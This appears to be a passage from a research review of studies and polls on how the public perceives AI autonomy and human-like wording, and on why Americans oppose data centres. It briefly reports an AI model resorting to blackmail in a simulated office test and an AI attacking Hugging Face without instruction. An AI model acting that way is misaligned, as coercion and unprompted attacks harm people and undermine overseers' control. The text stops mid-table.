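Journalists and AI companies often write that a chatbot "thinks", "decides" or "wants" something. Critics object that such verbs lead readers to imagine a mind that isn't there. Even "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, may suggest that the chatbot perceives things. According to Hou and colleagues, critics worry that this language makes people overestimate AI, which can increase fears about lost jobs or encourage the police to rely on facial recognition. The rival view is that people fear AI because of what they hear it has done or may soon be able to do, and would be just as afraid if journalists described it in technical terms.

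Seeing AI as more human-like may not make it more frightening. In the metaphor survey by Cheng and colleagues, people who compared AI to something human trusted it slightly more, though that was only a correlation.

### An assistant that acts on its own

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing directly whether an AI that acts on its own seems more dangerous. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments on 2,702 American adults recruited through Prolific. All participants read about a fictional office assistant called Corion that did calculations and searched for information. Some also read that Corion was autonomous, could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others, and that it had once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat after a cool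 breeze blew into the room. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and had stayed off until somebody needed another calculation. The researchers also varied whether Corion was described as sentient, meaning able to sense and feel.

Participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate three statements about the harm that robots and AI might do, for example to future generations. The table gives the effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers.

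| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corion is autonomous or not | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2. Corion is sentient or not | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3. Both varied | 741 | About 0.24 | None detected |
| 4. Both varied, without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" | 1,451 | About 0.11 | None detected |

The figures of 0.24 and 0.11 are conversions from the paper's test statistics, using d ≈ 2√(F/df).

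These effects are small. With a d of 0.28, if you picked one reader of each description at random, the one who read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. With a d of 0.11, the figure is 53%. The two descriptions were clearly different. In the first experiment, readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, and readers of the other version rated it at 12.

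The effect may be small partly because the questions were about robots and AI in general, while participants had read about only one imaginary assistant, Corion. Every participant also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which may have made them pity it more than fear it. Seeing AI as an agent can produce sympathy as well as fear. In the first experiment, autonomy increased support for treating AI with respect (0.44) more than it increased perceived harm (0.28).

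Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does. In their second experiment, sentience did increase perceived threat, with an effect of 0.32, but probably mainly by suggesting autonomy. People who read only that Corion had feelings also rated it about 37 points higher for autonomy, although nobody had told them it was autonomous. Once the researchers specified both qualities, sentience no longer had a detectable effect, though Pauketat and colleagues also mention that ChatGPT's arrival may have changed how people reacted. The difference between autonomy and sentience is clear in the third experiment but weak in the fourth, where even the effect of autonomy only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). The conclusion fits the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, in which the public leaned towards expecting a loss of control but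 against expecting AI to become conscious.

Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds. People who saw more harm in AI supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, a rise of 0.28 in perceived harm would increase support for bans by only about 0.14 (0.28 × 0.51). The first experiment found an increase of 0.12, which is close to that prediction but too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. The bans also fit Corion poorly, since one of them was on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Złotowski and colleagues found that describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research.

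### Machines, tools and companions

Corion doesn't exist, so participants had no earlier opinion of it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked instead about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video.

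The machine video explained how a chatbot predicts the next word, and the tool video described what chatbots are useful for and how to get better answers. The companion video called chatbots "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend. The machine and tool videos showed the chatbot as a labelled box, while the companion video showed it as a robot.

Participants then rated chatbots on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not merely repeating what they had heard. A new sample of 604 people responded to the videos in much the same way in August 2025.

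| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including free will and intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

A short video can therefore make chatbots seem somewhat more like minds. But it did not persuade many people that chatbots are agents, since the average rating for the group of traits that includes free will and intentions stayed near the bottom of the scale. Some of the effect also wore off with use. In the 2025 study, participants answered factual questions with help from an invented chatbot that was often wrong or contradicted itself. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who rated chatbots after this task rated their cognitive abilities lower than those who did so before it (5.41 against 5.83).

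Chen and colleagues did not ask whether chatbots seemed dangerous. The nearest measure was trust in what chatbots write, which averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. People who watched no video fell in between, so the tool video may have raised trust rather than the companion video lowering it. Someone can also doubt a chatbot's facts without fearing it. And a caring friend is a poor example of the kind of agent that people fear. They might have reacted very differently to a video of a chatbot that pursued its own plans against its owner's wishes.

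### The same facts in different words

Hou and colleagues tested the critics' complaint about language more precisely. Between January and May 2026, their 815 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles. Four of the five groups read neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers edited each article into two versions with the same facts. For example, both versions of one article said that nobody fully understands large language models, but one referred to "how they think and make the decisions they do" and the other to "the mechanisms behind them".

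The fifth group, of 97 people, read three warnings: a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article on why the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Anthropic's account of the simulated office in which Claude resorted to blackmail.

Hou and colleagues compared the two wordings using Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the chatbot and recommendation articles, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, the competence of AI teachers. The results on fear of losing control were about seven times as likely if wording made no difference as if it had an effect.

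The table shows how average answers changed on three of the measures, each on a five-point scale.

| Articles read | People | Belief that humans may lose control | View of AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Chatbots, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Recommendations, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
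| Recommendations, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Warnings | 97 | −0.14 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

People who read the warnings came to see AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The evidence that their view of AI's effect on society changed is extremely strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of a change. The average rating fell by 0.40, which is what would happen if four in ten readers each moved one step down the scale and the rest stayed where they were.

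Hou and colleagues call the effect of the warnings on fear of losing control inconclusive, but they compared answers to different questions. Before reading, participants responded to fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they responded to stronger ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were stronger, but it fell least among people who had read the warnings. The warnings therefore probably did increase fear of losing control relative to the other groups. The difference from people who read about chatbots was modest (about 0.2 of a point), and some of it may be due to chance, since the warnings group had only 97 people.

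The subject of the neutral articles also seems to have mattered more than their wording. Belief that humans may lose control fell by about 0.35 among those who read about chatbots and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. Within each subject, the two wordings differed by at most 0.12. This roughly fits the rival view, since a system that suggests films gives people less reason to worry about control than a chatbot that nobody fully understands.

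The statement about turning AI off has no baseline because participants saw it only after reading. But Hou and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, so other researchers could at least calculate how many people in each group agreed with it.

Another result suggests that fear might affect language as well as the other way round. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and those who had read the warnings used more human-like language about the chatbot the second time. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, below the minimum of 3 they set even for moderate evidence. The readers may also have been copying the style of the warnings, which the researchers had not edited.

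### Why both results can be right

Describing AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening, while describing it in human-like terms did not, perhaps because only the first changed what the AI could do. Pauketat and colleagues compared an AI that could start itself and choose new goals with one that could do neither. Hou and colleagues kept the AI's abilities the same and changed only the wording. Similarly, a driver learns no more about a car from reading that it "decides to brake" than from reading that "the braking system activates", but she has a new reason to worry if she reads that it can leave the garage by itself at night.

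Critics of human-like language could reply that readers infer abilities from words. Someone who reads that a chatbot "wants" something may conclude that it has goals, just as participants who read that Corion had feelings concluded that it was autonomous. This is possible, but the inference seems to have been weak in Hou and colleagues' study. Their participants were reading about familiar technology, and 89% had used a chatbot, so they could also draw on what they already knew. The choice of verb might have more influence on people reading about something new to them.

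Another possible explanation is that the effect is too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. Even changing Corion from wholly passive to wholly independent had an effect of only 0.11 in the largest experiment, and changing the words alone may have a smaller effect still. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects may exist and could matter when millions of people read such language every day.

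We don't know how long these effects last, because participants in all three projects answered within minutes of reading or watching. Chen and colleagues' second study found that the videos still worked nine months later, but it tested new people, so it doesn't show whether the original viewers still felt the same way. The effects of one article could fade within a day, and years of reading that AI "thinks" could have an influence that a single session wouldn't detect. Readers of the warnings may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. This is less likely to affect the comparison between two versions of the same neutral article, since each participant saw only one.

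### Warnings from company heads and a real attack

The warnings in Hou and colleagues' study combined a famous scientist's fears with an account of what an AI had done in a test, so we can't tell which mattered more. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence on this, though it is much rougher. Its two rounds of focus groups separated conservatives from liberals.

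In the first round, warnings from the company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the story of the attack on Hugging Face replaced these warnings and had a "sizable persuasive effect", according to Engagious. Some listeners may have suspected the company heads of exaggerating to make their products sound powerful. Participants could believe a story about an actual attack without trusting the people who sell AI, although they still had to trust the script.

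Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores, so the size of the effect can't be compared with those from the experiments. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. Participants then brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the mention of Hollywood had made such references likely. Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for AI safety rules, so it had an interest in finding one that worked.

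The story of the attack doesn't clearly favour either side of the dispute. It reports what AI did, and it seems to have succeeded where general warnings failed. But the AI attacked without anyone telling it to, so anyone who believes the story accepts much of the agent view. Engagious could have tested whether people were frightened by the damage or by AI acting on its own by telling some groups that human criminals had used AI to carry out the same attack. If those groups had been just as horrified, the damage would have been what frightened them.

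### Autonomy and dependence

None of these four studies varied whether AI depends on people or electricity separately from whether it acts on its own. Pauketat and colleagues came closest, because the passive Corion needed somebody to turn it on and the autonomous one did not. But the autonomous version also chose its own goals, so people could have found it more threatening because of its independence, its goals or both. And although it could turn itself on, people might still have been able to turn it off. Independence and choosing one's own goals may be hard to separate because people associate both with autonomy. When Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 people in a pilot study to rank the capacities they associated with autonomy, "independence from others" was among the main ones, alongside free will and changing one's own goals.

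Chen and colleagues did not mention electricity, data centres or paid workers in any of their videos. In the companion video, they said that chatbots learn from "human feedback" but not who provides it. Hou and colleagues put people back into some of their plainer sentences. For example, they changed a statement that recommendation systems influence what people buy to say that companies use the systems to influence what people buy. This made no detectable difference to fear of losing control. However, it reminded readers only that companies use the software, not that it would stop without them.

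To test properly whether dependence reassures people, researchers would need four versions of Corion. It would either choose its own goals or follow orders, and either rely on staff and a power station or maintain and power itself. If dependence is reassuring, a Corion that chooses its own goals should seem less dangerous when it relies on staff and a power station than when it maintains and powers itself. If both seemed equally dangerous, people would be reacting only to Corion choosing its own goals, and telling them how much electricity and labour AI needs would do little to calm them.

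## Whether opposition to data centres is opposition to AI

The experiments on Corion and on chatbots tested what people think of software. Americans have taken a much firmer stand against the data centres it runs in, and commentators disagree about why. Some think that people who oppose a data centre are objecting to AI, and target the building because it is the one part of AI they have a chance of stopping. Others think that people object to what the building would do to their bills, water and surroundings, and would feel much the same if it only stored photographs. Rules on AI should reduce the opposition if it is about AI, but if it is about the building, a developer could do more by paying for new power lines and keeping the noise down.

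### How far opposition has risen

Three pollsters repeated the same question over time, and all found a large rise in opposition to data centres. One was Heatmap, a climate news outlet that polls registered voters. The other figures below come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and a poll that Politico (2026) published shortly before the November midterm elections.

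| Pollster | Where the data centre would be | Opposed at first | Opposed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Near where you live | Just over 40% (2025) | 71% (May 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | In your area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico | Within three miles of your home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |

In Heatmap's first poll, voters were about equally split between support and opposition, but by May only 21% were in favour. Annenberg's comparison is the most reliable of the three, because 1,241 of the 1,320 people it interviewed in the summer had also answered in the spring (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The increase it found therefore came mainly from people changing their minds, not from a different mix of respondents.

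Opinion has also turned in Virginia, which has the dense cluster of sites known as "Data Center Alley". In 2023, 69% of voters there said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports that this share fell sharply in a newer poll with the same question, and that data centres are now almost as unwelcome as nuclear power plants.

The direction is much clearer than the level of opposition. In the same month that Heatmap found 71% opposed, Napolitan News Service (2026) found 40% opposed and 49% in favour. Its question described a data centre as powering the internet for telehealth, streaming and smartphones, and did not mention AI, electricity or water. Wording probably mattered in March too. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% opposed a local data centre for AI, while Annenberg's survey found that only 49%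 opposed a new data centre. Gallup's question named AI, and Annenberg's let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea.

The newest poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, dates from 23 November. It doesn't show that opposition has fallen since Heatmap's poll found 71%, because the pollsters and questions differ. A safer conclusion is that between half and seven in ten Americans now oppose a data centre near them.

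Residents who could vote on data centres were at least as hostile. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counts 47 local measures on ballots in ten states on 3 November. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. These places are not typical of the country, because such measures usually reach the ballot only where people are already arguing about data centres. Lundry concludes that the vote was about household bills and not about AI, but the results alone cannot show that, because they don't record whether people voted out of fear of higher electricity bills or of AI that nobody can control.

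### The case that data centres stand in for AI

Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May 2026. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, the results show that opposing data centres has become a way to express anger at a future with AI that many people don't want. Its main evidence is that only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home.

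That figure means little without the same figure for supporters, which Axios does not give. In this poll, 34% would oppose a data centre near their home and 38% would support one. If 3% of supporters knew of one nearby, opponents would outnumber supporters by more than two to one among people who knew of one, and living near a data centre would seem to make people more likely to oppose one. If 20% of supporters did, supporters would outnumber opponents by nearly three to one in that group. Nearness would appear to make no difference only if the share were about 8%. Most Americans know of no data centre nearby, so most members of almost any group would say they know of none.

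People can have local reasons for opposing a data centre even if they don't live beside one. Few people live next to a landfill site, but plenty would object if the council put one at the end of their road, and nobody would take that as a protest against consumerism.

Axios also cites a Pew poll, which is better evidence because it compared people who live near an existing or planned data centre with people who don't. Their views differed little, which suggests that first-hand experience isn't what turns most people against data centres. But opponents may have learned about water and bills from the news, so the poll doesn't show that their real objection is to AI.

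Support for halting construction everywhere is harder to explain as a purely local objection. In Milltown's survey, 49% supported a temporary ban on building data centres, so at least 15% of voters wanted the ban without opposing a data centre near their own home. Heatmap found that Americans were as likely to back a nationwide halt as one in their own state. Noise and traffic near home give people no reason to stop construction a thousand miles away. They might support a wider halt because they worry about the climate or the national electricity supply, or because they want to spare other towns the same trouble.

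Opinions may also be less settled than these figures imply. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, asked 2,187 people in March about bans at national, state and county level. Forty-five percent were not sure about a national ban. About 10% of the sample supported a ban at some level but also supported a data centre in their own county.

Experiments with wording are more direct evidence that AI itself puts people off. In August, the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 adults whether they would support building more of four kinds of facility in America. The results appear in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centres built.

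| Facility | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
| Data centres for storing government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| Data centres for training AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Net support was 20 points lower for a data centre that would train AI than for one that would handle banking and streaming. Even an AI company's offices, which need no cooling towers, were less popular than data centres for banking. But respondents may have thought that the AI data centre would be larger. Masley, the blogger who checked claims about AI's water use, makes this point about a similar poll. The newest AI data centres are often far bigger than older ones, so someone who cared only about water and electricity would have reason to prefer the one for banking.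 To rule this out, Public First would have needed to describe both data centres as having the same size and power supply.

The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia ran a randomised experiment comparing reactions to data centres with reactions to warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but treat a proposed data centre as a chance to judge the AI industry.

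This is the strongest statement of the case, though the study's design limits what it can show. The researchers could randomly assign the building each person read about, but not that person's existing view of AI. If people who disliked AI were also more hostile to data centres, something else about them, such as a general distrust of large companies, might explain both. The wording of the question also matters. In an earlier survey, the institute had asked about a data centre "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology", and wording like that prompts people to think about AI.

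Other surveys also link dislike of AI to dislike of data centres. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports the same pattern across groups of Texans.

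| Texans | Oppose a data centre in their community | Expect AI to harm the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 61% |
| Republicans | 44% | 40% |
| Rural residents | 62% | 55% |
| Suburban residents | 60% | 54% |
| Urban residents | 45% | 36% |

The match is close, but there are other possible explanations. Democrats tend to worry more about the environment, and rural Texans live where much of the recent conflict over data centres has taken place. Henson's poll did not ask people why they opposed data centres, and he claims only that doubts about AI probably contribute to the opposition.

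### The case that people object to the buildings

Masley gives the fullest argument for taking opponents at their word. In his review of the polling, he concludes that the backlash is "about data centers and the claims people believe about them". He first argues that people aren't opposing data centres to punish technology companies, because the companies building the largest ones are fairly popular. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, though the figure for Meta is 22%. People who wanted to limit Amazon's power could also oppose its warehouses, but in Public First's poll only 23% would oppose a warehouse in their community, while 44% would support one.

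This is a good argument against explaining the opposition by resentment of particular companies, but a weaker one against explaining it by dislike of AI. A person can like next-day delivery and still not want AI to take her job. On AI, Masley relies mainly on two observations: opponents of data centres seldom mention AI when pollsters ask for their reasons, and concern about AI has changed little since ChatGPT appeared, while opinion of data centres has fallen sharply.

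He attributes the collapse to years of news stories about water shortages and rising bills, some of them accurate and some badly wrong. He admits that this conclusion suits him, since he has written a great deal against exaggerated claims about data centres, and that he could be mistaken. He has withdrawn one piece of evidence, apparently the Rainey Center's 31-point shift on water recycling. A reader pointed out that the figure might mean only that 31% of voters became more favourable, by any amount, so it is weak evidence of how many changed sides.

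Annenberg's survey supports Masley on timing. While opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, the share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Seb Wride of Public First says opposition to data centres reflects "growing concern about AI in general", but Annenberg found no such growth in the months when opposition increased most clearly.

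However, an attitude can begin to influence other opinions without becoming stronger. A woman who has always disliked a supermarket chain may start to oppose a building site near her home when she learns that the chain owns it, even though her view of the chain hasn't changed. Many Americans could have made a similar connection in 2026 as they learned what the new data centres were for. Annenberg could test this with its existing data, because it interviewed nearly all the same people twice. Dislike of AI probably helped turn people against data centres if most of those who changed their minds had already expected harm from AI in the spring, but probably didn't if they came equally from AI optimists and pessimists.

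Annenberg also found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed data centres almost equally, at 64% and 60%. This is not strong evidence that the two attitudes are separate, because a large difference was unlikely even if they were related. If pessimists about AI were 30 points more likely than everyone else to oppose data centres, the 25-point gap in pessimism would produce a gap in opposition of only seven or eight points (0.25 × 30). The actual gap of four points is not far below that, given the size of the groups.

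Age is a better clue to whether people oppose data centres because of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But Annenberg found that 70% of adults under 30 opposed data centres, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. If opposition to data centres were mainly opposition to AI, older people should be the most opposed. Young people do react to the mention of AI, though. In Public First's poll, 25% of the youngest adults opposed data centres used for banking, and 38% opposed those used to train AI.

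The Harvard and MIT poll of November 2025 asked people how they expected a data centre to affect pollution, jobs, growth, quality of life and electricity prices in their area. Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard calculated how closely each belief went with support. People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That difference fell by about half once he took the other beliefs into account, and quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

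Ansolabehere did not include beliefs about AI in his comparison, so his result can't show whether local life matters more than AI. "Quality of life" is also so broad that it may partly restate people's opposition rather than explain it. Someone who dislikes the idea of a data centre for any reason, including its purpose, is likely to say it would make the area a worse place to live.

The poll found that people judged data centres much as they judged other industrial projects. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centres 0.51, car factories 0.57 and warehouses 0.61. The University of Virginia's researchers reached the opposite conclusion the following summer. The two findings may both have been right at the time, because data centres seem to have become unusually unpopular in less than a year. By August 2026, they were the least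 popular of the ten kinds of local development that Public First tested, with net support 22 points below that of power plants.

In June, the University of Virginia's researchers also asked people who did not already support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% said they would need more than $1 million, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). This willingness to take compensation suggests that many people see local drawbacks that money could make up for. But a person who feared AI might also accept the money, reasoning that one building would not change AI's future. Respondents also did not have to honour their answers.

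### Why the format of the question matters

Pollsters have asked Americans for their reasons in several ways, and the share who mention AI depends heavily on how they asked.

When Gallup let people reply in their own words in April, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* adds that 22% mentioned quality of life, 14% dislike or distrust of AI, and 12% the loss of jobs to AI. Some people may have given both AI reasons, so Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI in some form.

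Academic researchers asked a similar open-ended question in August. Their *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that 28% of respondents raised the environment, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. One of those who distrusted AI wanted it "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". That is an objection to AI itself, which a developer could not resolve by reducing noise.

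Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 adults to tick everything on a list that they would think about when deciding whether to support a data centre in their community. Of these adults, 58.8% ticked higher energy or water prices, 50.4% environmental harm, 43.7% job losses from AI or automation, and 36.5% AI changing society for the worse. University of Virginia researchers asked people to rate how much each of five listed factors, including "AI development", had influenced them. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had influenced them.

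| How people answered | Survey | Who answered | Share who cited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own words | Gallup | Opponents | 14% to 27% |
| In their own words | Talking Points Memo | Adults in an August survey | 13% |
| By ticking items on a list | Verasight | All adults | At least 44% |
| By rating five named factors | National Security Institute | Supporters and opponents | About 80% or more |

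These results contradict each other less than they seem to. As with fears of losing control, more people cite AI when a pollster names it than bring it up themselves. Verasight's respondents also included supporters and undecided people, and they were saying what they would think about rather than why they were opposed. The rating question is the least informative, because it is easy to say that something influenced you a little, and AI's development may have influenced supporters in a data centre's favour.

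The order of reasons varies less between surveys than the percentages do. In both open-ended surveys and on Verasight's list, more people cited the environment or the use of resources than cited AI. Gallup's main question was about data centres "for artificial intelligence", so its respondents had been reminded of AI, yet about three-quarters of opponents gave only other reasons. A few may have left AI out because it was already in the question.

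### What people say at meetings and online

People also give their reasons outside polls, at local government meetings. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of these meetings and found 1,707 that discussed data centres. They split those discussions into about 10,000 short passages and used a language model to record the topics and tone of each. Land use, infrastructure, electricity and water came up most often, each in roughly 25% to 40% of discussions, while noise and traffic appeared in 10% to 15%. In meetings where members of the public did most of the talking, the share of negative passages was about 60 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. The tone was slightly positive in meetings where only officials spoke.

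The study seems to support the local explanation, but the researchers gave the language model no category for AI. A resident's warning that AI would destroy her profession would have counted under jobs or under no category. Meetings also encourage people to talk about local effects, because a council can refuse a project over noise or water much more easily than over AI's effect on humanity's future. Someone who opposes AI therefore has a strategic reason to raise local objections, such as the water supply.

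People on the discussion website Reddit have no such reason to hold back. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) analysed 798 posts about data centres and 102,328 comments. Opposing posts outnumbered supportive ones by 2.6 to one. It sorted the arguments against data centres into four main groups: the use of scarce resources (42.8%), secrecy and disputes over how companies choose sites (34.2%), political opposition (13%), and the accountability of politicians and companies (8%).

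None of the four groups is about AI as such, though complaints about unaccountable companies come close to the industry view. Resource complaints were bound to be common among the "against" posts, because the researchers told the language model to label any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, costs or health as being against data centres. The finding about secrecy is more useful because no labelling rule produced it. It suggests that people resent companies and officials making decisions in secret, a motive that the usual choice between AI and local costs leaves out.

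### The AI Policy Institute's comparison

The AI Policy Institute came closest to testing whether rules on AI would reduce opposition to data centres. It gave 1,007 likely voters three choices about data centres in their community (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
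| Data centres with AI rules, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| No new data centres, or data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for a local ban on data centres was 19 points lower when the alternative came with rules on AI. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) attributes this difference to attaching safety rules to "the very same facility". If that is right, a third of the support for a ban (19 of 57 points) was a demand for rules on AI.

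The comparison does not isolate AI safety, because the rules were a package. They could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and "job protections such as worker retraining or transition support". A voter who worried about unemployment but not about dangerous AI had a good reason to switch. In the first choice, the alternative to a ban left users with all the responsibility for illegal activity and the companies producing the models with no additional regulation. Some voters may have chosen the ban mainly to reject those terms. The institute did not test any other kind of promise. Requiring data centres to pay for their own electricity, with no rules on AI, might have reduced support for a ban just as much.

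The institute probably asked every voter all three data-centre questions instead of randomly assigning voters to different versions. It says it used split samples for several topics, but it lists these three questions one after another without separate sample sizes, which it gives for questions that only some people answered. If everyone answered all three, the 19-point drop can't be due to different people answering, but the earlier questions could have influenced answers to the later ones. By the time voters chose between a ban and a regulated data centre, most had just said they preferred the regulated data centre to an unregulated one, and some may have chosen it again to be consistent.

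The institute also overstates how many people would accept a regulated data centre. It reports 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, but those figures come from a question that offered only regulated or unregulated data centres. When people could also choose a ban, 54% of Republicans chose the regulated data centre, while Democrats split evenly, with 44% for the regulated data centre and 44% for a ban. The press release claims "majority support" once rules are attached, but overall 47% chose the regulated data centre when a ban was available.

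### How much each explanation accounts for

Public First's poll allows a rough comparison of the two explanations, because it asked about building data centres both in America and in people's own communities. Opposition to data centres in America was 24% when they were used for banking and streaming and 33% when they were used to train AI, nine points more. When the poll asked about "a new data center" in the respondent's own community, without giving a purpose, opposition was 46%. Location therefore added at least 13 points, and perhaps more, since some people will not have been thinking of AI. On net support the effects are closer, at 20 points for AI and 18 for location. The questions were not identical, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that both effects are real and that neither is much larger than the other.

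Opponents more often cite the effects of the data centre itself than AI. When Gallup asked for their reasons without offering a list, roughly one in seven to one in four mentioned AI. Up to a third of those who preferred a ban to an unregulated data centre seem to have given up the ban in return for rules on AI and help for workers. A reasonable estimate is that AI is a main reason for 15% to 35% of opponents, and that resources, bills and the character of the area are the main reasons for most of the rest. AI is probably a lesser reason for many of the rest too. People put up with noise and higher bills more readily for something they want, such as a hospital, and many Americans don't much want what an AI data centre provides.

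Opposition to data centres rose during 2026, but Annenberg found no increase in negative opinions of AI or in the desire to regulate it, so neither can explain the rise. More people heard about data centres, more developers proposed them, and much of the news about them was bad. Some people who already disliked AI may also have connected that dislike with a new data centre for the first time, but nobody has yet measured how many.

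## Whether beliefs about dependence change support for controls

If most people came to believe that AI cannot run without staff, electricity and chips, support for controlling it could rise or fall. Some would feel safer and see less need for new laws, since a machine that needs people seems unlikely to get rid of them. Others would decide that laws could work, because officials can count chips, inspect buildings and cut off the power.

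### Two conclusions from one belief

Believing that AI depends on workers, electricity and data centres isn't enough to conclude either that controls are unnecessary or that they can work, because people may be able to withhold what AI needs and still not do it. People who share this belief can disagree about whether a system's owners would act. Someone who thinks controls are unnecessary trusts whoever runs a system to stop it in time, while someone who thinks controls can work expects companies to hesitate and wants a law that makes them act.

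Beliefs about what AI depends on are relevant to judging how likely a disaster is without a law and how much of that danger a law would remove. Multiplying these two estimates gives a rough idea of how useful the law seems.

| A person's view | Chance of disaster without the law | Share of the danger the law removes | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning what AI depends on | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
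| Afterwards, if mainly reassured | 1% | 80% | 0.8 points |
| Afterwards, if mainly persuaded that laws can work | 8% | 80% | 6.4 points |

The same fact makes the law seem less than half as useful to one person and about three times as useful to another.

Policies also have effects unrelated to AI escaping control. Two people could both believe that a chatbot would stop at once if its data centres lost power, but only one of them might trust the engineers to cut the power.

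| Proposal | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
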